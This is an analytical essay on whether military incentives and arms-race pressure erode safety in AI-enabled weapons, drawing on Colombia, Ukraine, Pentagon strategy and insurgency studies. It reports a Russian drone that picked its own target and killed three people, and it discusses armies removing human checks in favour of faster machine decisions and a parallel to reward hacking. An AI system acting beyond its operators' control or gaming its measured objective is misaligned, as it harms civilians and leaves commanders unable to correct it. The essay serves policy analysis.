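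Colombia had far weaker checks when it rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and thousands of civilians died. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army offered money, holidays and promotion for results against armed groups. A secret 2005 directive set no limit on the number of rewards for killing low-ranking guerrillas and let units justify a killing with intelligence obtained afterwards. Soldiers murdered civilians, placed weapons on the bodies and reported them as enemy dead. Colombians call these killings "false positives", and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights put the number of victims at up to 5,000.

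Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. In the model, soldiers can put effort into killing guerrillas or civilians, and more civilian deaths count towards measured success where local courts are weaker. They compared municipalities from 2000 to 2010 and found that false positives rose more where courts were weak and where colonels hoping to become generals commanded more of the brigades. Real guerrilla deaths fell during the years of strong incentives, and places with more colonels saw no discernible improvement in security. The researchers say their estimates don't establish causation, though the two kinds of municipality had not been diverging before the incentives began.

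The Colombian killings were deliberate murders and involved no AI, but they bear on the requirement that an army notice its errors, because the army's own statistics recorded them as successes. US units in Vietnam, where promotion also depended on body counts, had a rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. Recognition software trained on such records would learn the false labels. The guerrillas did not stop the practice in Colombia. The government ended the incentives after the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá.

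Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits war imperfectly, however. Their principal can reward the measured task less, but a state can't ask its enemy to punish jammed drones less severely. The state would have to use the model's other remedies, such as restricting what the agent may do or giving the unmeasured task to someone else, for example a testing office that earns nothing from hits. The model also assumes that the principal wants the unmeasured work done. A government that places little value on foreign civilians has no conflict with its engineers when they neglect civilian safety. The harm is then an externality, and better management inside the army wouldn't remove it.

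### When work on one task helps the other

The prediction that effort will shift away from the unmeasured task fails if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. In the model, C₁₂ is then negative, so a stronger reward for the measured task increases effort on both. For example, a teacher might find it easier to teach thinking to pupils who read well. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a principal should then reward the measured task more strongly.

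Optimists about military AI in effect assume that C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on the failures an enemy can exploit makes other failures easier to fix. For some work they are probably right. A sharper camera, or a larger set of correctly labelled images, helps software both pick out a disguised tank and recognise a tractor. An engineer who has already built the tools to retrain a model against decoys can add school buses to the training data with little extra work.

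Other safety work takes resources away from fighting. An analyst who spends ten minutes checking whether families still live in a building can't spend that time looking for the next target. Testing how a planning model behaves in a crisis takes specialists away from improving its plans, and work on jamming seems unlikely to reduce the effort those tests require. It is therefore more useful to ask, for each safety property, whether the army is already doing the work it requires than to claim that safety and effectiveness generally go together or conflict.

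### An illustration: when to fire

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the extent to which better technology can protect civilians if its owner cares little about them.

A system observes 900 civilians and 100 fighters and scores each person on how much they resemble a fighter. Civilians' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fighters' scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, so the groups overlap. The system fires at everyone who scores above a threshold. It hits more civilians if the threshold is low and misses more fighters if it is high. The owner picks the threshold that minimises the total harm it suffers from both kinds of error.

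Let a missed fighter cost the owner 1 and a civilian hit cost it c. The best threshold is the score at which the fighters the owner would gain by lowering it slightly are worth exactly as much as the additional civilians would cost. If m is the fighters' mean score, this gives

threshold = m/2 + ln(9c)/m

where the 9 is there because civilians outnumber fighters nine to one. The table compares an owner for whom a civilian hit costs as much as a missed fighter (c = 1) with one for whom it costs a ninth as much (c = 1/9).

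| Situation | Cost of a civilian hit | Threshold | Civilians hit | Fighters hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (m = 2) | Equal | 2.10 | 16 | 46 |
| Starting point (m = 2) | One ninth | 1.00 | 143 | 84 |
| Fighters use camouflage (m = 1) | Equal | 2.70 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Fighters use camouflage (m = 1) | One ninth | 0.50 | 278 | 69 |
| Better sensing (m = 3) | Equal | 2.23 | 12 | 78 |
| Better sensing (m = 3) | One ninth | 1.50 | 60 | 93 |

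The two owners start with identical technology, but one hits about nine times as many civilians as the other. An engineer who tested how well the software tells the groups apart would find no difference between the two owners' systems.

Better sensing reduces the low-cost owner's civilian hits from 143 to 60, although this owner may have wanted only to hit more fighters. Optimists expect this by-product, and it is large. But 60 is still almost four times the equal-cost owner's 16 civilian hits with the worse sensor. To get down to 16 without caring more about civilians, the low-cost owner would need a sensor that separated fighters from civilians by 4.2, more than twice the original distance.

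Camouflage has the opposite effect because of how the owner responds to it. If an owner that counts a civilian hit as a ninth of a fighter hit left the threshold at 1.00, camouflage would cut fighter hits from 84 to 50 and leave civilian hits at 143. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 hits 19 more fighters and 135 more civilians. This owner counts those civilians as equal to only 15 fighters, so it lowers the threshold. An owner that counts civilian and fighter hits equally raises the threshold instead and almost stops firing, since most of the people it could still hit are civilians. This protects civilians but gives up nearly all of the system's military value, which a commander under attack may be unwilling to do.

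In a real war, advances in camouflage and sensing would alternate, so the danger to civilians would depend partly on which was ahead. The calculation also assumes that both owners know exactly how well the camouflage works and that civilians' scores never change. An enemy who used Kwik's printed bags to make civilians resemble fighters could do more damage than calculated here.

Even an owner indifferent to civilians loses money by hitting one, because the shot is wasted. Expensive munitions therefore give civilians some unintended protection, and cheaper ones give them less. If the low-cost owner's cost per civilian hit halved at the starting point, the best threshold would fall to 0.65 and the system would hit about 231 civilians and 91 fighters. Law, politics and conscience can give the owner further reasons to avoid hitting civilians, and someone has to decide how much those reasons count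 when setting the threshold. *Bad, mad, and cooked* argues similarly that the parameters developers write into real targeting software can raise or lower the number of civilian deaths an army accepts as a military necessity.

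## The view that military competition rewards unsafe traits

An army that places little value on civilian lives may not fix a dangerous weapon. Some people fear the worse possibility that competition favours states that make their weapons more dangerous. If a state gained a large enough advantage by testing less, dropping human checks or optimising for a crude measure of success, its rivals would have to copy it or lose. Safety properties could then get worse even in armies that wanted to keep them.

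### Deploying before a rival does

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a risky technology, where the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology can rise through three levels, at a pace set by chance. Every turn, each state decides whether to deploy and, if so, how capable a version. At a given level of knowledge, a more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, such as an accidental war. Only a state at the third level can deploy without risk.

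The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The researchers call e enmity, and it measures how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. Because e lies between 0 and 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified, one-turn version shows why a state that is behind might take the risk anyway. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability d. With probability n nothing happens, and the rival goes on to win. Otherwise the state that was behind wins. Its two choices are worth

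waiting = −e

deploying = −d − ne

so it deploys if e(1 − n) is greater than d. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and the chance that nothing happens is 50 per cent, it deploys when e is above 0.2. Against a fairly friendly state, with e at 0.1, it waits. Against an enemy, with e at 0.5, deploying is worth −0.35 and waiting is worth −0.5, so it deploys.

This calculation leaves out the rival's losses. With e at 0.5, the two states' payoffs add up to −0.65 if the weaker one deploys and −0.5 if it waits. One of them loses the race in either case, and deploying adds a chance that both suffer something worse. The payoffs don't include neutral countries.

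Another assumption of the model is that a disaster harms the state that caused it as much as it harms the rival. Many failures of military AI would do much less harm to the state responsible. If that state suffered only a fifth of the harm, because most of the victims were foreign civilians, it would deploy whenever e was above 0.04. However, a state may take too much risk even when a disaster would mainly hurt itself. Stafford and colleagues analysed this case and found that both states could still end up worse off than if they had been able to commit to caution, because each feared losing.

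In the full game, a state that is far behind gives up, since cutting corners would hardly improve its chances. The most reckless state is somewhat behind, hostile to the leader and capable enough to win with what it has. More hostility never makes the race safer. If the trailing state catches up, it may become more careful, because more knowledge lets it get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster.

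Safety work can even increase the overall chance of disaster. In one of the researchers' examples, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back while the gap lasts. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy it. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although further reductions would help.

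These results depend on the assumption that safety reduces performance, which optimists such as Horowitz dispute. Stafford and colleagues accept that the best design for winning may sometimes be safer in some respects. They also assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage, whereas in Ukraine each side has usually gained small advantages that the other soon countered. Their model leaves out any bargaining advantage a state might get from seeming reckless.

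Some historical evidence suggests that militaries trade safety for speed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Militaries also tolerate many accidental deaths. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

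The Osprey's schedule came from budgets in Washington, and no enemy was about to field a rival aircraft. The case shows that a military can rush even when the victims are its own people, but it doesn't show that competition caused the rush. Scharre expects competition to make such rushing worse, especially in wartime.

### Losing the link to the operator

President Eisenhower secretly gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. Stafford and colleagues explain that he wanted the commanders to be able to act if they couldn't reach him, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war. An army whose drones may be jammed faces a similar choice, on a smaller scale, about whether to let them act when their operators can't reach them.

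A remote pilot watches the target on video and can break off the attack if they notice a mistake, unless jamming cuts the link. CSIS's estimates for Ukraine suggest that a drone that can finish the attack alone is far more likely to hit. Russian jamming crews presumably don't care whether a human supervises the drone, but their jamming makes drones that rely on human supervision less effective.

How much control the army gives up depends on when the software takes over. The Ukrainian guidance modules take over only for the last stretch, but the pilot may then lose the chance to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, the army can accept a wasted flight or let the drone search for one itself. Katola's report of a Russian drone that chose its own target and killed three people suggests that Russia has already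 let a drone do this at least once.

Both armies can also counter jamming without autonomy by flying drones on a fibre-optic cable, which carries the signal without radio. DroneXL (2025) reported that Russia's fibre-optic drones were proving resistant to jamming. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, so in this case jamming encourages a design that keeps the human check. But a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly. The strip of ground that drones make deadly has widened to between 18 and 24 miles, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and longer flights may favour autonomy.

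Armies may also remove human checks because people are slow. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made faster decisions than its own human-machine teams, "even if they're bad". Scharre thinks people and machines working together would make the best decisions with current technology, but machines alone would be faster. Each state might automate only to keep up, and all of them could end up with less control over a war than they wanted.

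Scharre compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose a similar pause on two armies.

Militaries sometimes restore a human check, as the US Air Force did with Patriot after the shootdowns of 2003, but those victims were on its own side. Better software might also weaken the case for keeping a check. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial improvements might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remained.

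### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's points scheme shows what an army can reward when it measures results closely. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told The Washington Post that "the more you destroy, the more you receive". Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. Fedorov told the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units were taking part by July 2025. By November 2026, units had received more than 774,000 pieces of equipment through the online market, according to the ministry's count in Averre's report.

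The government now classifies the point values, but journalists had already published many of them. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches at West Point, collected these in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026):

| Confirmed result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 |
| Wounding a drone operator | 15 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| Damaging a tank | 20 |
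| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Destroying a mobile rocket launcher | Up to 70 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone's help | 120 |

A basic attack drone required 1.3 points, so killing a soldier earned enough points for nine drones and capturing one earned enough for 92. The largest reward on this list was for capture, which spared the soldier's life. An analyst in Kyiv told the BBC the practical reason, which is that Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers.

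The scheme also rewards some work that protects Ukrainian soldiers. Units can earn points when ground robots carry supplies, which spares drivers a dangerous trip. In two weeks of December 2025, officials verified 4,300 such missions by 82 units, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). They had also begun to record evacuations by robot and had verified about 60.

The points system doesn't seem to account for civilian harm. The BBC, The Washington Post and Alcala don't mention a deduction for hitting civilians or a reward for calling off a doubtful strike. The ministry doesn't mention either in *Updated e-Points system*, where it announced points for snipers and air defence crews. The classified values could include a deduction, and soldiers remain subject to the laws of war whatever their score.

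Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme may improve compliance with those laws, because a unit has to show that it hit a military target and investigators can use the video later. But they also point out that units may be free to hold back footage of questionable attacks. A unit might also strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points, though Bird and Lukomski expect the shortage of munitions to discourage this.

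Soldiers have found ways to collect points without helping the war effort much. One told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. This resembles reward hacking, except that the soldiers understand what their commanders want.

Units with more points also get more equipment, so the system could spread careless habits as well as encourage them. Suppose two units start with the same number of drones, and one calls off a tenth of its strikes because it isn't sure who is in the building. If points were their only source of drones, and hits rose in proportion to drones, the careful unit would have little more than half as many drones as the other after six rounds of spending. The gap would be smaller in practice because the market supplements ordinary procurement. Most civilians have left the front, so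 there may also be few such strikes to call off. No published evidence shows that careful Ukrainian units score lower. But the ministry does want successful tactics to spread, and it now multiplies the points for innovative uses of drones to speed this up.

### What the Pentagon's strategy rewards

The Pentagon, a much larger buyer, states in its AI strategy what it intends to reward. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). His willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed has attracted attention, but he doesn't define alignment. He may have meant the goals of AI systems, or only agreement among the department's many offices. His instructions about measurement and money are clearer.

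Hegseth wants monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI, and a ranking of a wider group by "speed and impact". Decisions about which systems to fund or drop will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion".

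The 30-day target would create pressure to shorten testing. A two-month trial would finish after the model was in use, unless the developer had provided the model early. Results from the previous model might not apply, because successive versions can behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor did in Anthropic's evaluations. A supplier that waited for the trial to finish would do worse on one of the department's main criteria.

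Hegseth also calls for removing "blockers" and lists data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. He might regard testing itself as an obstacle, or he might want to remove whatever slows it down. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could perhaps waive parts of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because it is a department policy, though Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

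Contracts for AI services must also permit "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. This removes any limits a supplier might set that are stricter than the law requires. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the strategy leaves out the department's AI ethics principles but doesn't explicitly withdraw its stated preference for human control. Commanders could therefore disagree about how much control they must keep.

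Hegseth never mentions harm to civilians, but some of what he asks for could make weapons safer. He wants feedback from users within days, and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Faster delivery of Patriot's corrected software might have saved the soldiers who died at Dhahran in 1991. But faster feedback helps mainly with faults that users notice, and a staff officer who receives a plausible but wrong target may never learn that it was wrong.

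"Mission impact" could also include civilian harm. Hegseth left the measures to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could count a strike on the wrong building as a failed mission and deduct civilian deaths from a system's score. Since the score affects funding, developers would have a strong reason to avoid civilian harm. The office would need investigators to find out who had died, and a low count might only mean that nobody had investigated. But Ukraine rewards captures, which shows that a government can create an incentive for restraint when it wants the result.

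### Pressure or choice

Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race. He used a definition that requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, and his denial has held up less well than his warning about safety. He feared that leaders who believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing, which he called a "race to the bottom" on safety. He therefore advised governments not to talk of an arms race, since this might encourage their rivals to do the same, but Hegseth's memorandum uses the phrase "AI arms race".

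If the danger comes partly from what leaders believe, they have some freedom to act differently. Scharre notes that armies also want weapons they can trust and control, and suggests that states strengthen this incentive by investing in testing and being open about how they test. The Pentagon's record partly supports him. It published ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2021 its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a testing framework that included real-time monitoring. The Pentagon was competing with China then too, so competition alone can't explain why the 2026 strategy reads so differently.

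Congress has also asked for more than speed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, reports that committees in both houses wrote defence bills for 2026 that called for rules for governing AI and teams to oversee and assess models. The memorandum is thus the policy of one administration, and a later one could replace it. But Defense One calls it the third such acceleration strategy in four years. The Biden administration's 2023 version also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models, and this push for speed survived the change of president better than the ethical principles did.

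In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using talk of a race with China to replace older military safety standards with weaker ones. Under the older approach, engineers first need a limit on acceptable risk for a particular use. At the strictest standard level the paper describes, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The engineers then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the limit in the setting where people will use it.

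AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. They also offer scores on general tests, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider poor evidence that a model can safely pick targets. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than testing vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West think weaker standards will harm American forces as well as civilians, because enemies can exploit unreliable systems. They agree with the optimists that safety helps an army fight, but doubt that armies will recognise this in time.

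The charge fits the Pentagon's 30-day target, which came nine months after the paper. But Khlaaf and Myers West document changes in language and procedure, and don't measure whether military systems now fail more often. They also dismiss alignment work as speculative, although a system that meets every limit its engineers thought to set could still have learned the wrong goal.

Stafford and colleagues' main historical example suggests that rivalry needn't lower safety standards. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for deciding how much risk the public should accept from nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year. Regulators and elected officials later set strict rules for nuclear plants while the United States was racing the Soviet Union to build warheads. Nuclear weapons had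 a worse safety record. Stafford and colleagues recount that American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, and that some of those errors nearly started a war.

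## Does killing civilians cost the side that does it?

If killing civilians makes an army more likely to lose, an army that protects them has an advantage even if nobody in it cares about them. An owner who treats hitting a civilian as one-ninth as bad as missing a fighter, as in the threshold example, would then be making a military mistake and might eventually learn from it. Most of the statistical evidence comes from Iraq, Afghanistan and Chechnya, where armies fought insurgents who lived among civilians.

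### Iraq: more attacks and fewer tips

It is hard to measure whether civilian deaths cause attacks, because heavy fighting kills civilians and also tends to continue. A simple comparison could show more attacks after civilian deaths even if the deaths had no effect. *Who Takes the Blame?*, by Condra and Shapiro, addresses this problem by using the element of chance in civilian deaths. Soldiers may fight equally hard in two weeks, but a stray bullet kills a civilian only if one happens to be in its path. The Iraqi data fit this idea. The number of insurgent attacks in a district closely followed the previous week's number (a correlation of 0.95), while the number of civilians the US-led Coalition killed was almost unrelated to the previous week's (0.04).

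The study covers all 104 Iraqi districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Condra and Shapiro took data on 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces from military records, and civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. Insurgents tended to attack more in the week after the Coalition killed more civilians, and less in the week after they themselves killed more civilians while attacking soldiers.

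The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In one analysis, Condra and Shapiro compared districts where attacks had followed a similar course over the previous five weeks. Each civilian the Coalition killed predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. A typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so one incident led to

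0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9 more attacks

The average district had about six attacks a week, so this is a substantial increase. But Condra and Shapiro's main regression, which related weekly changes in deaths to weekly changes in attacks, gave an estimate of only 0.0027 per 100,000 residents. At that rate, it would take more than 60 such incidents to produce one more attack. They note that the two methods use different samples and needn't agree exactly, but a sixtyfold gap means the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

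The increase lasted two to five weeks and came from the more urban districts. In the regression, it was statistically clear only in districts where no single group (Sunni, Shia or Kurdish) made up more than about two thirds of the population. The matched comparison, however, found a larger effect in Sunni districts.

Condra and Shapiro think the reason is that people are less likely to give information to soldiers who have just killed someone on their street. An insurgent who buries a bomb beside a road needs the neighbours not to report it. After Coalition killings, insurgents made more attacks with rifles and roadside bombs, which witnesses can easily give away, and fewer with rockets and mortars, which insurgents can fire from far away. One would expect this shift if insurgents had less reason to fear informers.

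The US government later declassified weekly counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to Coalition and Iraqi forces. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used these counts to test the explanation directly in 13 provinces over 60 weeks from June 2007. Each civilian casualty the Coalition caused led to about 0.8 fewer tips in that province the next week, and each one insurgents caused led to about 0.5 more. Provinces averaged roughly 20 tips a week, so a Coalition strike that killed five civilians would reduce the next week's tips by about four, or a fifth of the average.

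Losing four tips can matter a lot, since a single tip often led to a raid that captured weapons or a prominent insurgent. Insurgents evidently took the hotlines seriously. According to internal US documents that Shaver and Shapiro obtained, three out of four calls were harassment or death threats, apparently in part to keep the lines busy.

These studies are good evidence that killing civilians in Iraq hurt the side that did it militarily. However, an army would have trouble noticing this harm. One more attack in a district that already has six a week looks like bad luck. The attack also hits whichever patrol is on the road, not the aircrew who dropped the bomb or the engineers who built their software. Researchers needed years of records from the whole country to find the connection.

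### Afghanistan: more recruits

Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, seem at first to contradict the Iraqi result, although Condra and Shapiro worked on both studies. They found that civilian casualties increased violence in Afghanistan, but the same method showed no such effect in Iraq.

For Afghanistan, they used the NATO-led force's records from January 2009 to March 2010, which listed 4,077 civilians killed or wounded and about 25,000 violent incidents. They divided the period into two-week intervals and measured average violence over the six weeks after each interval. A typical incident, in which the force killed or wounded two civilians, led to about one more violent incident over six weeks in an average district of 83,000 people. The effect peaked 14 weeks after the casualties.

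A loss of tips should help insurgents at once, so this delay suggests a different cause. Condra and colleagues think that relatives and neighbours of the victims joined the insurgency, which needed time to absorb them. The increase stayed within the district where the casualties occurred. It was almost entirely in Pashtun areas, where some scholars say custom obliges a man to avenge his family.

The two Iraqi results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Condra and Shapiro measured week-to-week changes and found an increase that soon faded. The study of both countries looked for a change in the longer trend, and an increase that fades within weeks can easily disappear in a six-week average. The effect in Iraq was therefore brief, whereas in Afghanistan it appeared only in the longer trend.

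Condra and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. Insurgents need both fighters and secrecy. Iraq had many more foreign troops for its population, so a patrol was more often close enough to act on a tip, and insurgents gained a lot when the tips stopped. Afghanistan had fewer troops spread over a mostly rural country, so a tip was worth less there and a new recruit could do more damage before anyone caught him. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two wars to compare.

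The Afghan insurgents caused more than 86 per cent of recorded civilian casualties, and the study found no reliable sign that they suffered for it. So any penalty for civilian casualties doesn't necessarily fall on the side that causes most of them.

### Chechnya: fewer attacks after shelling

Russia's second war in Chechnya suggests that killing civilians can sometimes help the side that does it. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. He compared 73 places the Russians shelled with 74 similar places they didn't, counting insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. Attacks in the shelled places fell by 24 per cent relative to the others.

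As in Iraq, the study depends on chance having determined which villages were hit. Most of the shells came from a base that followed a Russian doctrine of firing at random times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. Lyall attributes most of the rest to accidents and drunken soldiers. The comparison would be worthless if the Russians had chosen villages where the insurgency was already fading, but neither the doctrine nor the soldiers' drunkenness seems likely to have singled out those villages.

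Lyall suggests that shelling might reduce attacks by driving people out of the countryside, which deprives insurgents of food, money and shelter. It might also turn villagers against insurgents who draw fire and can't protect them. Strikes that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

The strikes killed at least 265 people, or fewer than two per strike, which is close to the toll of a typical Coalition incident in Iraq. Deaths per incident therefore can't explain why the two wars differ. Nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers were in Chechnya, which is about the size of New Jersey, and about 5,000 people had disappeared during the war. A Chechen who wanted revenge had good reason to fear reprisals against the rest of the village.

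Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works*, tries to reconcile such findings by arguing that government violence provokes rebels up to a point and suppresses them beyond it. He examined Chechnya's 14 districts month by month from 2000 to 2012. His model predicts less than one rebel attack in a district after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and less than one again after a month with 250. He found a similar rise and fall in 60 to 96 per cent of the conflicts he examined in 71 other countries, depending on the data and the model.

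Zhukov counted government operations, including arrests, rather than dead civilians, so his figures don't show how many civilians an army would have to kill to reach the turning point. Most governments in his data stayed well below it, which may be why brutality so often appears to backfire. If he is right, an army can avoid the backlash either by killing fewer civilians or by using so much force that the survivors are too frightened to resist.

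According to Zhukov, better information from sources such as facial recognition also helps a government suppress rebels with less violence. AI could therefore spare many bystanders. But the people a government wants to identify include its opponents' supporters, many of whom are civilians, and a system that identified them perfectly would serve the government's purpose without protecting them.

Research has not settled whether attacks on civilians suppress or intensify insurgent violence. *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (December 2025), an article about Syria, described the existing findings as contradictory.

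### Wars between states

In the Iraqi and Afghan studies, civilians could hurt an army that harmed them by withholding tips about bombs or joining the insurgents. Civilians in a war between states usually have less of this power. A family in Kyiv has no tips to withhold from the Russian army, and Ukraine already conscripts soldiers, so anger at a missile strike may not add many recruits. Civilians under occupation are an exception, since they can still inform on the occupier.

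Attacks on civilians might still affect a war between states by changing how long a country is willing to fight. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) surveyed 2,580 Ukrainians on this question between December 2024 and January 2025. Each person chose between pairs of strategies that differed in expected deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, the territory Ukraine would give up and who would govern it afterwards. Half of the participants saw strategies with up to 160,000 military deaths over the next year, instead of 24,000 over three months.

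The war's heavier toll made no significant overall difference to people's choices. They still rejected a Russian-controlled government whatever the toll, though they were somewhat more willing than in 2022 to give up land or accept neutrality. People more affected by the war were more willing to make concessions, but opinion hadn't shifted more in places that had seen more violence.

Polls suggest similar endurance in Ukraine, though it has recently weakened somewhat. The German broadcaster DW reported that in late January 2026, when Russian strikes had cut heat and power in temperatures as low as minus 25 degrees, 65 per cent of Ukrainians were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary, up from 62 per cent in the autumn. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026) reported that the figure had fallen by early March and that the pollsters couldn't tell whether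 the fall was temporary.

None of this suggests that Russia has gained much by attacking civilians. But attacks that achieve little won't push an army to change its weapons unless they also make it lose battles. Ukrainians who would refuse to surrender anyway don't fight much harder after a Russian drone hits a bus.

Governments also tend to attack civilians when they are desperate to win. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an article in *International Security*, attributes such attacks to two causes: long wars of attrition, in which states want to save their own soldiers' lives, and plans to annex territory. Russia's war in Ukraine has both features. Valentino, Huth and Croco examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that democracies, or countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, deliberately killed fewer civilians. Both works concern deliberate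 killing, whereas AI is more likely to contribute to civilian deaths through mistakes. However, a government that is willing to kill civilians on purpose has little reason to pay for software that avoids killing them by accident.

### What American commanders wanted

After two decades of fighting insurgents, senior American officers mostly came to believe that protecting civilians helps them win. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Under the plan, it placed specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians lived and worked, question doubtful targets and investigate deaths. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research.

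Soon after taking office in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders how far to cut the civilian-protection programme. Former and current officials told ProPublica that he had expected the commanders to share his view that it was "woke" (Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). He let them choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most. The commanders responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme.

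Leaders of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Hegseth's staff that the programme to protect civilians "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". They warned that cutting it would make soldiers more likely to misidentify targets. People who know which buildings contain families also know more about which ones contain fighters, so in this case work on protecting civilians also made it easier to target fighters.

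Hegseth cut the programme anyway. Its staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had wanted to keep 16 people and said it needed at least nine, but by the start of the war on Iran it had one. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said the earlier team had ten people. The whole effort had cost about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. The Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

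A May 2026 evaluation of the programme by the Pentagon's internal watchdog (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 but finished none of them by the September deadline. Slow hiring and weak leadership had already delayed the work before officials stopped holding meetings, lost staff and ended funding for a database of civilian harm due to open that October. The inspectors warned that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. The Joint Staff disputed some of these findings, and the Pentagon's policy chief saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance.

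Officers told the inspectors that the cuts would hurt the military as well as civilians. A strike on the wrong target wastes a munition and diverts staff to deal with the consequences. The officers also expected more local resistance, damaged alliances, longer wars and better material for enemy propaganda. These are professional judgements, and officers may exaggerate the value of staff they want to keep. But combat commanders had little obvious reason to defend a programme that slowed them down unless they thought it useful.

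The episode supports Horowitz's claim that soldiers want accurate weapons, but it also shows that their preference may matter little. The commanders understood the consequences of hitting the wrong people, but Hegseth, a politician who didn't share their view, overruled them. No enemy had shown that the programme was a weakness. About a year later, in a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the department to put speed first in AI.

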